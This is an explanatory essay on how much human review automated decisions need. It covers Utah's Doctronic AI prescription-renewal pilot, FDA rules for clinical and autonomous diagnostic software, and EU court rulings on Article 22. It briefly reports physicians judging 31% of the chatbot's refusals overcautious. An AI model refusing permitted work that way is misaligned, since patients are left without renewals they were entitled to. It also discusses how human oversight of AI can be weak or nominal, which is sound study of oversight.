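The chatbot must pass a case to a physician if the patient's information conflicts, the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who objected in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, the chatbot asks patients whether they have had the right blood tests, but the contract doesn't require it to obtain the results.

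Besides agreement rates, Doctronic must report how many requests the chatbot accepted and denied, any complaints, and any patient harm it becomes aware of. These reports could miss some harm, because a patient hospitalized two months after a bad renewal may not think to tell the company.

Every renewal carries a physician's name, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents as a safeguard that puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the signed contract, the licensing division will not discipline a physician who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only role in the renewal is as its named prescriber. This waiver is probably fair to the physician, who might otherwise be blamed for a decision they never saw. It also means that once physicians stop reviewing each renewal, the requirement to name one will be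 close to nominal.

Patients' right to sue was also weaker in practice than in the contract. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed removing the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The office now says in its published answers that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, although the JAMA Internal Medicine article, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required arbitration. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind an AI bears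 the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

### From approval to sampling

Under the contract, physicians first approve renewals before they go out, then check them afterward, and finally check only a sample. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, describes the first phase as a review of the first 250 patients, while Nonalgorithmic describes it as 250 requests in each group of medicines. The signed contract originally set the number at 250 patients in total. The state later amended it, and each medication group now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

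The amendment greatly extends the physicians' role. The contract's drug list has nine classes. If the medication groups match those classes, the chatbot must complete 2,250 prescriptions under full review before all nine can advance. Common drugs can advance while rarer ones wait, which seems sensible because a good record on blood pressure pills is poor evidence of how the chatbot will handle blood thinners. Full review could last years for a rarely requested class.

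The criteria for moving on are exact about volume and vague about quality. For the first phase, the contract lists three benchmarks:

- the share of eligible requests that the chatbot approves
- the share of its decisions with which physicians agree
- the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully

None of these measures has a numeric target. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. The AI office must approve the move to the second phase, so reaching 250 is not enough by itself. The office's published answers describe a stricter practice for clinical pilots in general, in which a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" and cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. If Doctronic has such a target, it is not in the signed contract. A target would be an improvement, but it would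 measure agreement rather than detection.

Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, which would be about 100 reviews, but the contract requires 1,000. The state's list of contract changes doesn't include one this large, so the signed terms are more reliable.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the licensing division, learned of the programme only after it had started. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), states that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

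On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions. Without that judgement, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the obligation to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

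The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that the pilot was still in its first phase, "where a licensed physician reviews every refill decision". They concluded that it was already operating safely at the standard of care and declined to suspend it "at this time".

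Utah's programme is a clear case of officials using a person's presence to defend a permission meant to reduce that presence. When the state launched the programme in January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as an evaluation of "autonomous AI". It was meant to test whether a chatbot could renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. When physicians objected, the main reason for continuing was that a physician still had to approve every renewal.

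The officials had other reasons too. Utah's legislature had created the AI office to run such tests and report back. Several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch, and the pilot included many of their suggestions. The chatbot could not start or change a treatment, and patients still had to see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals. The state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the agreement if the results were bad. The officials answered the charge about money by saying that the state had no financial interest in any company. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

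Their main argument was sound but limited. In April, a bad renewal could reach a patient only if a physician approved it, so there was little urgency to stop the programme. Suspending it would also have cut off evidence that both sides needed. Omaar (2026) argues in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* that programmes like Utah's can give patients useful tools while keeping clinical risk low. The reply was open about the later phases and was consistent with a cautious staged trial.

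But the board objected to the whole programme, and physician review addresses that objection only while the reviews continue. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians recognised that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but objected to any plan for an AI to approve them without a physician's review at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, likewise argued that renewals often need individual judgement and are not a low-risk task to automate. When the first phase ends, the state will need a different answer to these critics, based on what the reviews have found.

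The dispute did gain the board a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. Board members had complained most directly about being left out, and the state conceded that point but kept the programme.

### What the reviewing physician can see

In May, state officials repeated the same defence. Critics wanted the chatbot to access each patient's electronic health record, which can include laboratory results, diagnoses and notes from recent visits. Doctronic instead searches Surescripts, a prescription network that shows which drugs a patient has received but not how the patient is doing.

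In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring patients to provide a health record or have a free video appointment before a renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and record the reasons of those who declined. It argued, among other things, that physicians already reviewed every renewal in the first phase.

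That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewing physician who sees only what the chatbot has gathered is missing the same blood test. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer has the power to stop a renewal but lacks epistemic access to one of the main reasons for doing so. Reviewers can ask for more information, and some did, but they must first suspect that something is missing.

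The memorandum has better arguments about access. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help. Ordinary renewals are also often cursory. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results, and Utah pharmacists can already use their own records to give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed. But the office admitted that long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need.

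It also relied on the drug list, which supposedly excluded anything that needed routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposed requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots, along with a physician visit at about 90 days. It also recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The state has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

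### What the physicians found

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the chatbot recommended it. For every 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows.

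| Chatbot's decision | Physicians' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Don't renew | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | Physician thought the chatbot overcautious | 87 |

The physicians held up 65 of the 720 recommended renewals. In the second phase, those 65 would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Many of them were probably harmless, since the second physician usually saw no need for more information. The 22 that neither physician approved are more worrying.

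Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% figure, which is the more flattering one because a renewal counts against the chatbot only if both physicians object. If each physician independently spotted 80% of the chatbot's errors, both would spot the same error only 64% of the time, and the other 36% of errors would count as agreement. If each spotted only half, 75% of errors would count as agreement.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which had an obvious interest in a high score, though employees can still review honestly. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. Neither percentage measures the share of errors that reviewers caught.

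The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, gives some idea of how serious the disagreements were. Doctronic had rated them on a published medical scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the programme benefited patients.

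Doctronic has since reported no adverse events. Like a clean crash record with a safety driver in the car, this is weak evidence of how the chatbot would perform without physician review.

The chatbot may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought 31% of its refusals were too cautious. That would mean fewer needless delays for patients but probably more wrong approvals, and reviews of the stricter version would not show how many.

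Nonalgorithmic relays figures that offer the beginnings of an independent check. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and KUER, a public radio station, published them in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is much smaller than 72%, perhaps because many requests failed an identity check or involved a drug that wasn't on the list, so the chatbot never reached a decision. Both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals under review. If those 13 were among the renewals that the AI completed, they make up slightly more than 2% of that group.

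Ten volunteer clinicians are doing the state's own review. If they judge the cases without seeing what Doctronic's physicians decided, they could produce the first estimate of how many bad renewals those physicians missed. They would need the patients' medical records to do this well.

### Where the programme stood in late 2026

In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By September, most of the drug list was probably far from that point, because with fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two medication groups could have reached 250 prescriptions each. Under the original rule, the whole programme might already have qualified for the second phase. The contract's first term ended in October, and any extension needed a new state decision. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*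 (2026) described the pilot as still running under its agreement.

Meanwhile, Utah had approved more pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system goes further, as it is allowed to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved topical medicines. Expect Fitness is allowed to assess patients and provide physical therapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists postpartum physical therapy among the new uses. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on.

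So the state widened medical AI from renewals to diagnosis before most of Doctronic's drugs could have left full review. The wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong dose of a blood thinner, so this is less reckless than it may sound. The AI office says it starts clinical pilots under supervision and moves them out of it "on evidence, not on schedule". Outside evaluators will also examine new proposals for the office, which should make the evidence less dependent on the companies.

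The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's agreements don't limit the agency's authority, so it could still intervene later.

On 24 November the AI office, working with a state legislator, published a draft bill on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Under the draft, review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach patients, would not count. A system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

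The second and third phases of Doctronic's contract therefore contain no meaningful review under the office's own proposed definition. The first phase might also fall short for some drugs, because the draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too little time or information to judge the case.

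## How does the clinician's role decide what medical AI is allowed to do?

For at least some software that advises doctors, federal device law requires less human review than Utah's draft bill does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate such software if it lets doctors check the basis of its advice, whether or not they do. Medical software that isn't exempt usually needs the FDA's permission, and what its maker must prove depends partly on how much of the work a clinician still does.

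### When advice is not a device

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as section 520(o)(1)(E) of the main federal law on food, drugs and devices. Software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
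3. It supports health professionals, or makes recommendations to them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software makes it possible for doctors to do. A maker can meet it by plainly describing the algorithm, the data behind it and any missing patient information. The criterion doesn't require anyone to count how often doctors read this material or reject a recommendation.

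The first criterion applies regardless of what the doctor does. A program that finds tumours on a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every result. But the FDA may leave a program unregulated if it drafts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that deals directly with patients, like Doctronic's in Utah, can't rely on it.

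The FDA changed its reading of the criteria in January 2026, in guidance titled *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate."

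The number of drugs on the screen affects how much the doctor has to think. A doctor shown three antibiotics must choose one instead of just agreeing to the only one listed. But adding two unsuitable drugs to the list would do little to make anyone more careful.

The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the current text, software may estimate a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. Software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The FDA reasons that doctors facing an urgent decision probably won't have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people are in a hurry. Cooley complains that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support its concern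 about automation bias.

Most human presence requirements don't account for how much time the reviewer has, so this part of the guidance is a real improvement. But it accounts only for the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's workload. A family doctor with forty routine alerts to clear before lunch may have under a minute for each, and the software that produces those alerts can still qualify for the exemption.

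### What the software leaves to the clinician

Software that reads medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA classifies it largely by the task it performs, and that task determines what is left for the clinician to do.

| Type of software | What it does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Moves urgent-looking scans up the queue | Reads every scan |
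| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal | Reads the scan and judges each mark |
| Diagnosis | Scores a finding that the clinician has picked out | Finds the abnormality and makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and scores them | Makes the diagnosis |
| Autonomous diagnosis | Gives a result for the patient | Acts on the result without reading the image |

A manufacturer chooses one of these roles in its intended-use statement, which specifies what the device is for, who uses it and on which patients. The FDA then assesses the device for that use. The maker of an aid may have to show that clinicians do better with it than without it, while the maker of an autonomous device has to show that the device is accurate by itself.

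OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in May 2018, is an example of an aid. It marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, and the FDA described it as an adjunct that does not replace the clinician's own review of the image. Its maker, Imagen, tested the software alone on 1,000 X-rays and then compared how 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it. The second study was a serious test of clinicians using the software, but it used existing images, so Imagen did not have to recruit and examine patients.

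The intended-use statement limits how a company can market its product, but the FDA does not supervise the practice of medicine. If a busy doctor looks at the software's marks and only skims the rest of the X-ray, the agency is unlikely to find out.

### IDx-DR

A month before OsteoDetect, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. No physician interprets the photographs at that visit, but a physician must still order the test, review the result and advise the patient.

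The trial had to show that this worked in ordinary offices, without specialists. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, describes 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience with eye imaging and received four hours of training. At the same visit, professional photographers took more extensive images with a different camera. Three experienced readers graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. The trial therefore measured how much disease the software found, whereas Utah's published figures show only how often Doctronic's physicians agreed with its AI.

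Of the 900 patients, 819 had results that could be compared. The reported rates imply the following counts.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, in this case 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The company had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The published paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, corrects for this and reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

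The thresholds, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR narrowly passed the sensitivity threshold and would have failed it if it had missed five more patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true value might be below the threshold. About one in 23 negative results was wrong.

The FDA permits IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The company must provide training and make a new submission to the FDA for sufficiently large changes to the software. Patients with a positive result must see an eye specialist, and those who get no result must repeat the test or see a specialist. The software does not test for glaucoma, which diabetes may make more likely, so patients need a separate check for it.

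Most of these limits match the patients, camera and staff training that the company tested. The FDA's summary doesn't show that the company negotiated them in exchange for removing the specialist. The lack of glaucoma coverage is closer to a concession, because an eye specialist might have noticed glaucoma during the same examination.

Whether the 25 missed patients are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the software. In Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, FDA official Malvina Eydelman notes that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease and half of them see a specialist. Even if the specialists missed nothing, they would find 500 cases, while IDx-DR would find about 874 if all 1,000 patients took the test in their usual clinic. Those 874 would still need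 to see a specialist for treatment, and some wouldn't go. Even so, the software compares much better with this level of care than with a specialist's examination for everyone.

The FDA then cleared systems from other companies. It cleared EyeArt in 2020 and, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, AEYE-DS in November 2022, in the category created for IDx-DR. A 510(k) is a maker's application to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers still needed clinical evidence. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective trials of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran a new study in eight primary care practices for a version with a handheld camera. The FDA advised on the study's design,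 according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

### Normal scans in Europe

Europe has gone further with X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the EU. The software writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. At each hospital, it first analyses past X-rays, then writes reports that radiologists check, and only then reports alone.

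Requiring high confidence limits how many X-rays AI can clear without a radiologist. In a 2023 study, Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but was confident enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have reduced the number of reports radiologists had to write by about 8%. A lower confidence threshold would save more work, but ChestLink would also miss more disease.

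Breast screening may be next. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review.

With both IDx-DR and ChestLink, a specialist eventually sees the patients the software flags and will probably notice if it was wrong. No specialist sees the patients it clears, so a missed disease may go unnoticed until symptoms appear. Sensitivity is therefore the more important figure, and hospitals have good reason to keep checking some of the normal results after the trial period.

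### An offer the FDA refused

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned the FDA to exempt the four non-autonomous types of image software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The company argued in part that radiologists would "readily" detect any software change that affected safety, either from the images or through routine testing.

The FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that nobody may know whether the software and the radiologist are right about a particular patient until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also pointed out that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software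 on hold, partly because of problems with the testing or its results, even though many of the companies already had a cleared product.

This explicitly offered expert users as a partial substitute for review, and the FDA rejected the offer because it doubted that those users would detect the errors. Harrison.ai later repeated some of the petition's other arguments in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US. A shortage is a good reason to want more software, but it also leaves each radiologist less time to check it.

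Most comments on the petition opposed it, including those from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, which let the agency approve certain future changes to a device in advance.

The refusal may seem inconsistent with the decision support exemption, which relies on a doctor's ability to review advice. The best defence of the distinction is that a doctor can check a recommended drug against a guideline and the patient's kidney results, but may have no similar reference for judging a faint shadow on a scan. This defence is weaker for software that suggests a diagnosis from a long list of symptoms, because a doctor may understand every symptom and still be unable to tell whether the program weighed them correctly.

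### Generative AI

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a large language model to talk to patients with type 2 diabetes about their insulin. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the doses. The patient's clinician sets the rules for this algorithm in advance, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the blood glucose targets.

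The clinician does not approve each instruction, but the maximum dose limits the harm if something goes wrong. The language model could still cause an error within that limit, for instance by misrecording a spoken glucose reading.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists only "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The FDA relied on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, on the software documentation, and on UpDoc's similarity to an earlier insulin product. IDx-DR needed a trial with 900 patients. The clinician's role explains part of this difference, because the clinician's plan helped make the two insulin products equivalent. But UpDoc also uses a predictable formula and had a predecessor, while IDx-DR was the first of its kind.

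The number of other generative devices the FDA has cleared depends on the definition. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc unless the definition excludes models that only handle the conversation.

The FDA has no final policy on devices that generate open-ended answers or act on their own. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no rules. The paper suggests ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. From least to most independent, a function could give general information, recommend a particular action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

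Under this scheme, a person's presence is only one factor in the risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two examples of software that acts alone. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Telling a patient whether to go to hospital with chest pain also ranks high, although the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking, which is sensible because the patient may never call the doctor.

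The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it reaches patients in exchange for closer monitoring by the maker afterwards. Clinicians could review samples of real outputs as part of that monitoring, much as in the last phase of Doctronic's contract. The agency also asks whether supervisory software could do some of the monitoring, in which case the exchange might not involve a person.

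Part of this may already be happening. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short news item, describes a pilot that lets devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe.

Companies do not yet know what evidence a given ranking would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not matched its rankings to levels of testing or to existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but recommends that the agency refine them. By November, the FDA's discussion paper had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the agency had not announced a decision.

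### Does the doctor decide?

Critics argue that leaving the decision to a doctor reduces the evidence a company must produce without ensuring that the doctor reviews anything. For example, DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a commentary on the January guidance, argues that sophisticated software can avoid FDA oversight under the exemption if its maker presents it as support, keeps it away from urgent decisions and explains it well enough. The explanations will still vary in quality, and automation bias will remain.

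The evidence behind regulated devices is often thin too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the devices probably leave the decision to a clinician, but that doesn't prove the clinician's role caused the lack of evidence. Lunde also blames poor financial incentives and a system that lets new devices rely on their similarity to old ones. The IDx-DR trial measured disease detection rather than whether patients kept their sight, so removing the doctor did not produce evidence about patient outcomes either.

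Suppose a company sells a tool with IDx-DR's sensitivity as an aid to doctors. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the tool misses about 126. If a doctor examines every image independently and catches 80% of those, 25 patients go undiagnosed. If the doctor accepts the tool's answer without checking, all 126 do, even though the intended-use statement is the same.

Radiologists reply that doctors contribute much more than a second look at the software's answer. The heads of the two main American radiology societies argued in a 2020 letter to the FDA that physicians consider a patient's context and notice secondary findings (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). A radiologist looking for pneumonia may spot a broken rib, or know that last year's operation explains an odd shadow. The societies concluded that autonomous software was not yet safe enough to replace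 the physician. They have an obvious professional interest in that conclusion, but the limits on IDx-DR support part of it, since the software would not notice glaucoma.

The argument is strongest where a specialist would otherwise read the image with the patient's history available. It is weaker in a primary care clinic whose patients rarely see an eye doctor, because the software there often doesn't replace an examination. The argument also assumes that the doctor looks at the image. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the American College of Radiology lists a condition that would restrict the software to people qualified to read the images without it. Such a doctor could notice the broken rib, but only by reading the whole X-ray, not just the part the software marked.

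## When does adding a person take an automated decision outside the strictest rules?

Leaving a medical decision to a doctor can reduce the evidence a company must produce, and involving a person in a decision can lift a prohibition under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Article 22 does not apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision.

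That exemption is valuable because a company that decides by machine alone needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The company must also provide safeguards, which normally include a chance to have a human review the case and to contest the result. It must tell people about the automated decision and give them meaningful information about the logic. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

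Suppose a lender refuses 200,000 applications a year and pays its reviewers €30 an hour. Reviewing each refusal for 15 minutes costs €1.5 million a year, and reviewing each for one minute costs €100,000. If both count as human involvement, the lender saves €1.4 million by choosing the one-minute review. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much the reviewer must do.

Calling this a bargain is an interpretation, since companies don't negotiate the exemption. Every company that meets the law's terms gets it. Legislators may simply have wanted to keep the strictest rules for cases that nobody looks at.

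### A credit score that settles the matter

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman identified in court only as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. If so, Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA's scoring.

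The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The judges did not examine what bank employees did with the scores, because it was enough that the score played "a determining role".

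They also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could calculate the score without having to explain it, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Involving a person at the bank would have freed the agency from its duties, even though that person couldn't perform them.

The ruling makes it much harder to gain the exemption by placing a person at the end of the process. But the CJEU gave no figure for "strongly", and the evidence it relied on resembles a rate of agreement between scores and decisions. A bank whose staff check every poor score against payslips might still refuse 97% of those applicants because the scores are accurate. A bank whose staff never read the file could have the same refusal rate, and the ruling would probably cover the score in both cases. That seems right for OQ's complaint,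 since even a careful loan officer could not have told her how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam courts looked more closely at what the people did. Uber had permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which its software detects using dozens of rules. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree unanimously before an account was deactivated. The drivers did not contest this, and EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The first court therefore accepted that people had made the decisions, without examining how they made them.

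The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note, says Uber's internal protocols required the employees to consider facts besides the software's findings. But Uber did not explain to the court how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

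WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures of staff speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court found the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is sensible to require, because a driver accused of taking a detour to raise the fare can explain that a bridge was closed. But it is weak proof of oversight, because the interviewer might have had no power to change the result or might have already decided before asking any questions.

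The appeal court put the burden on Uber to show what its reviewers did, but did not require it to measure how many of the software's mistakes they caught. A company that reads the ruling closely could conclude that it needs better records and a short phone call, which would help some drivers but would not guarantee a careful review.

On the same day, the court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. British drivers wanted information about its "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and how it allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court again required human monitoring to be more than "a token act" and ordered Ola to provide the information. The summary doesn't describe any role for employees in producing the scores, so the case is less useful as a guide to how much review is enough.

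The court also limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note. A company with a genuine reviewer may therefore owe the driver less information than a company with none. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 upheld a request for information although the decision wasn't fully automated. His objection is hard to answer, because a driver has just as much reason to ask how a fraud score works when a reviewer trusted it.

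Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will close part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, even if a person makes them.

### A fine for having nobody there

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

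The finding was simpler than the one in the 2023 appeal. The CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Deactivations were temporary for suspected fraud and either temporary or permanent for low customer ratings. By the CNIL's account, nobody had any task to perform before a driver lost access to work.

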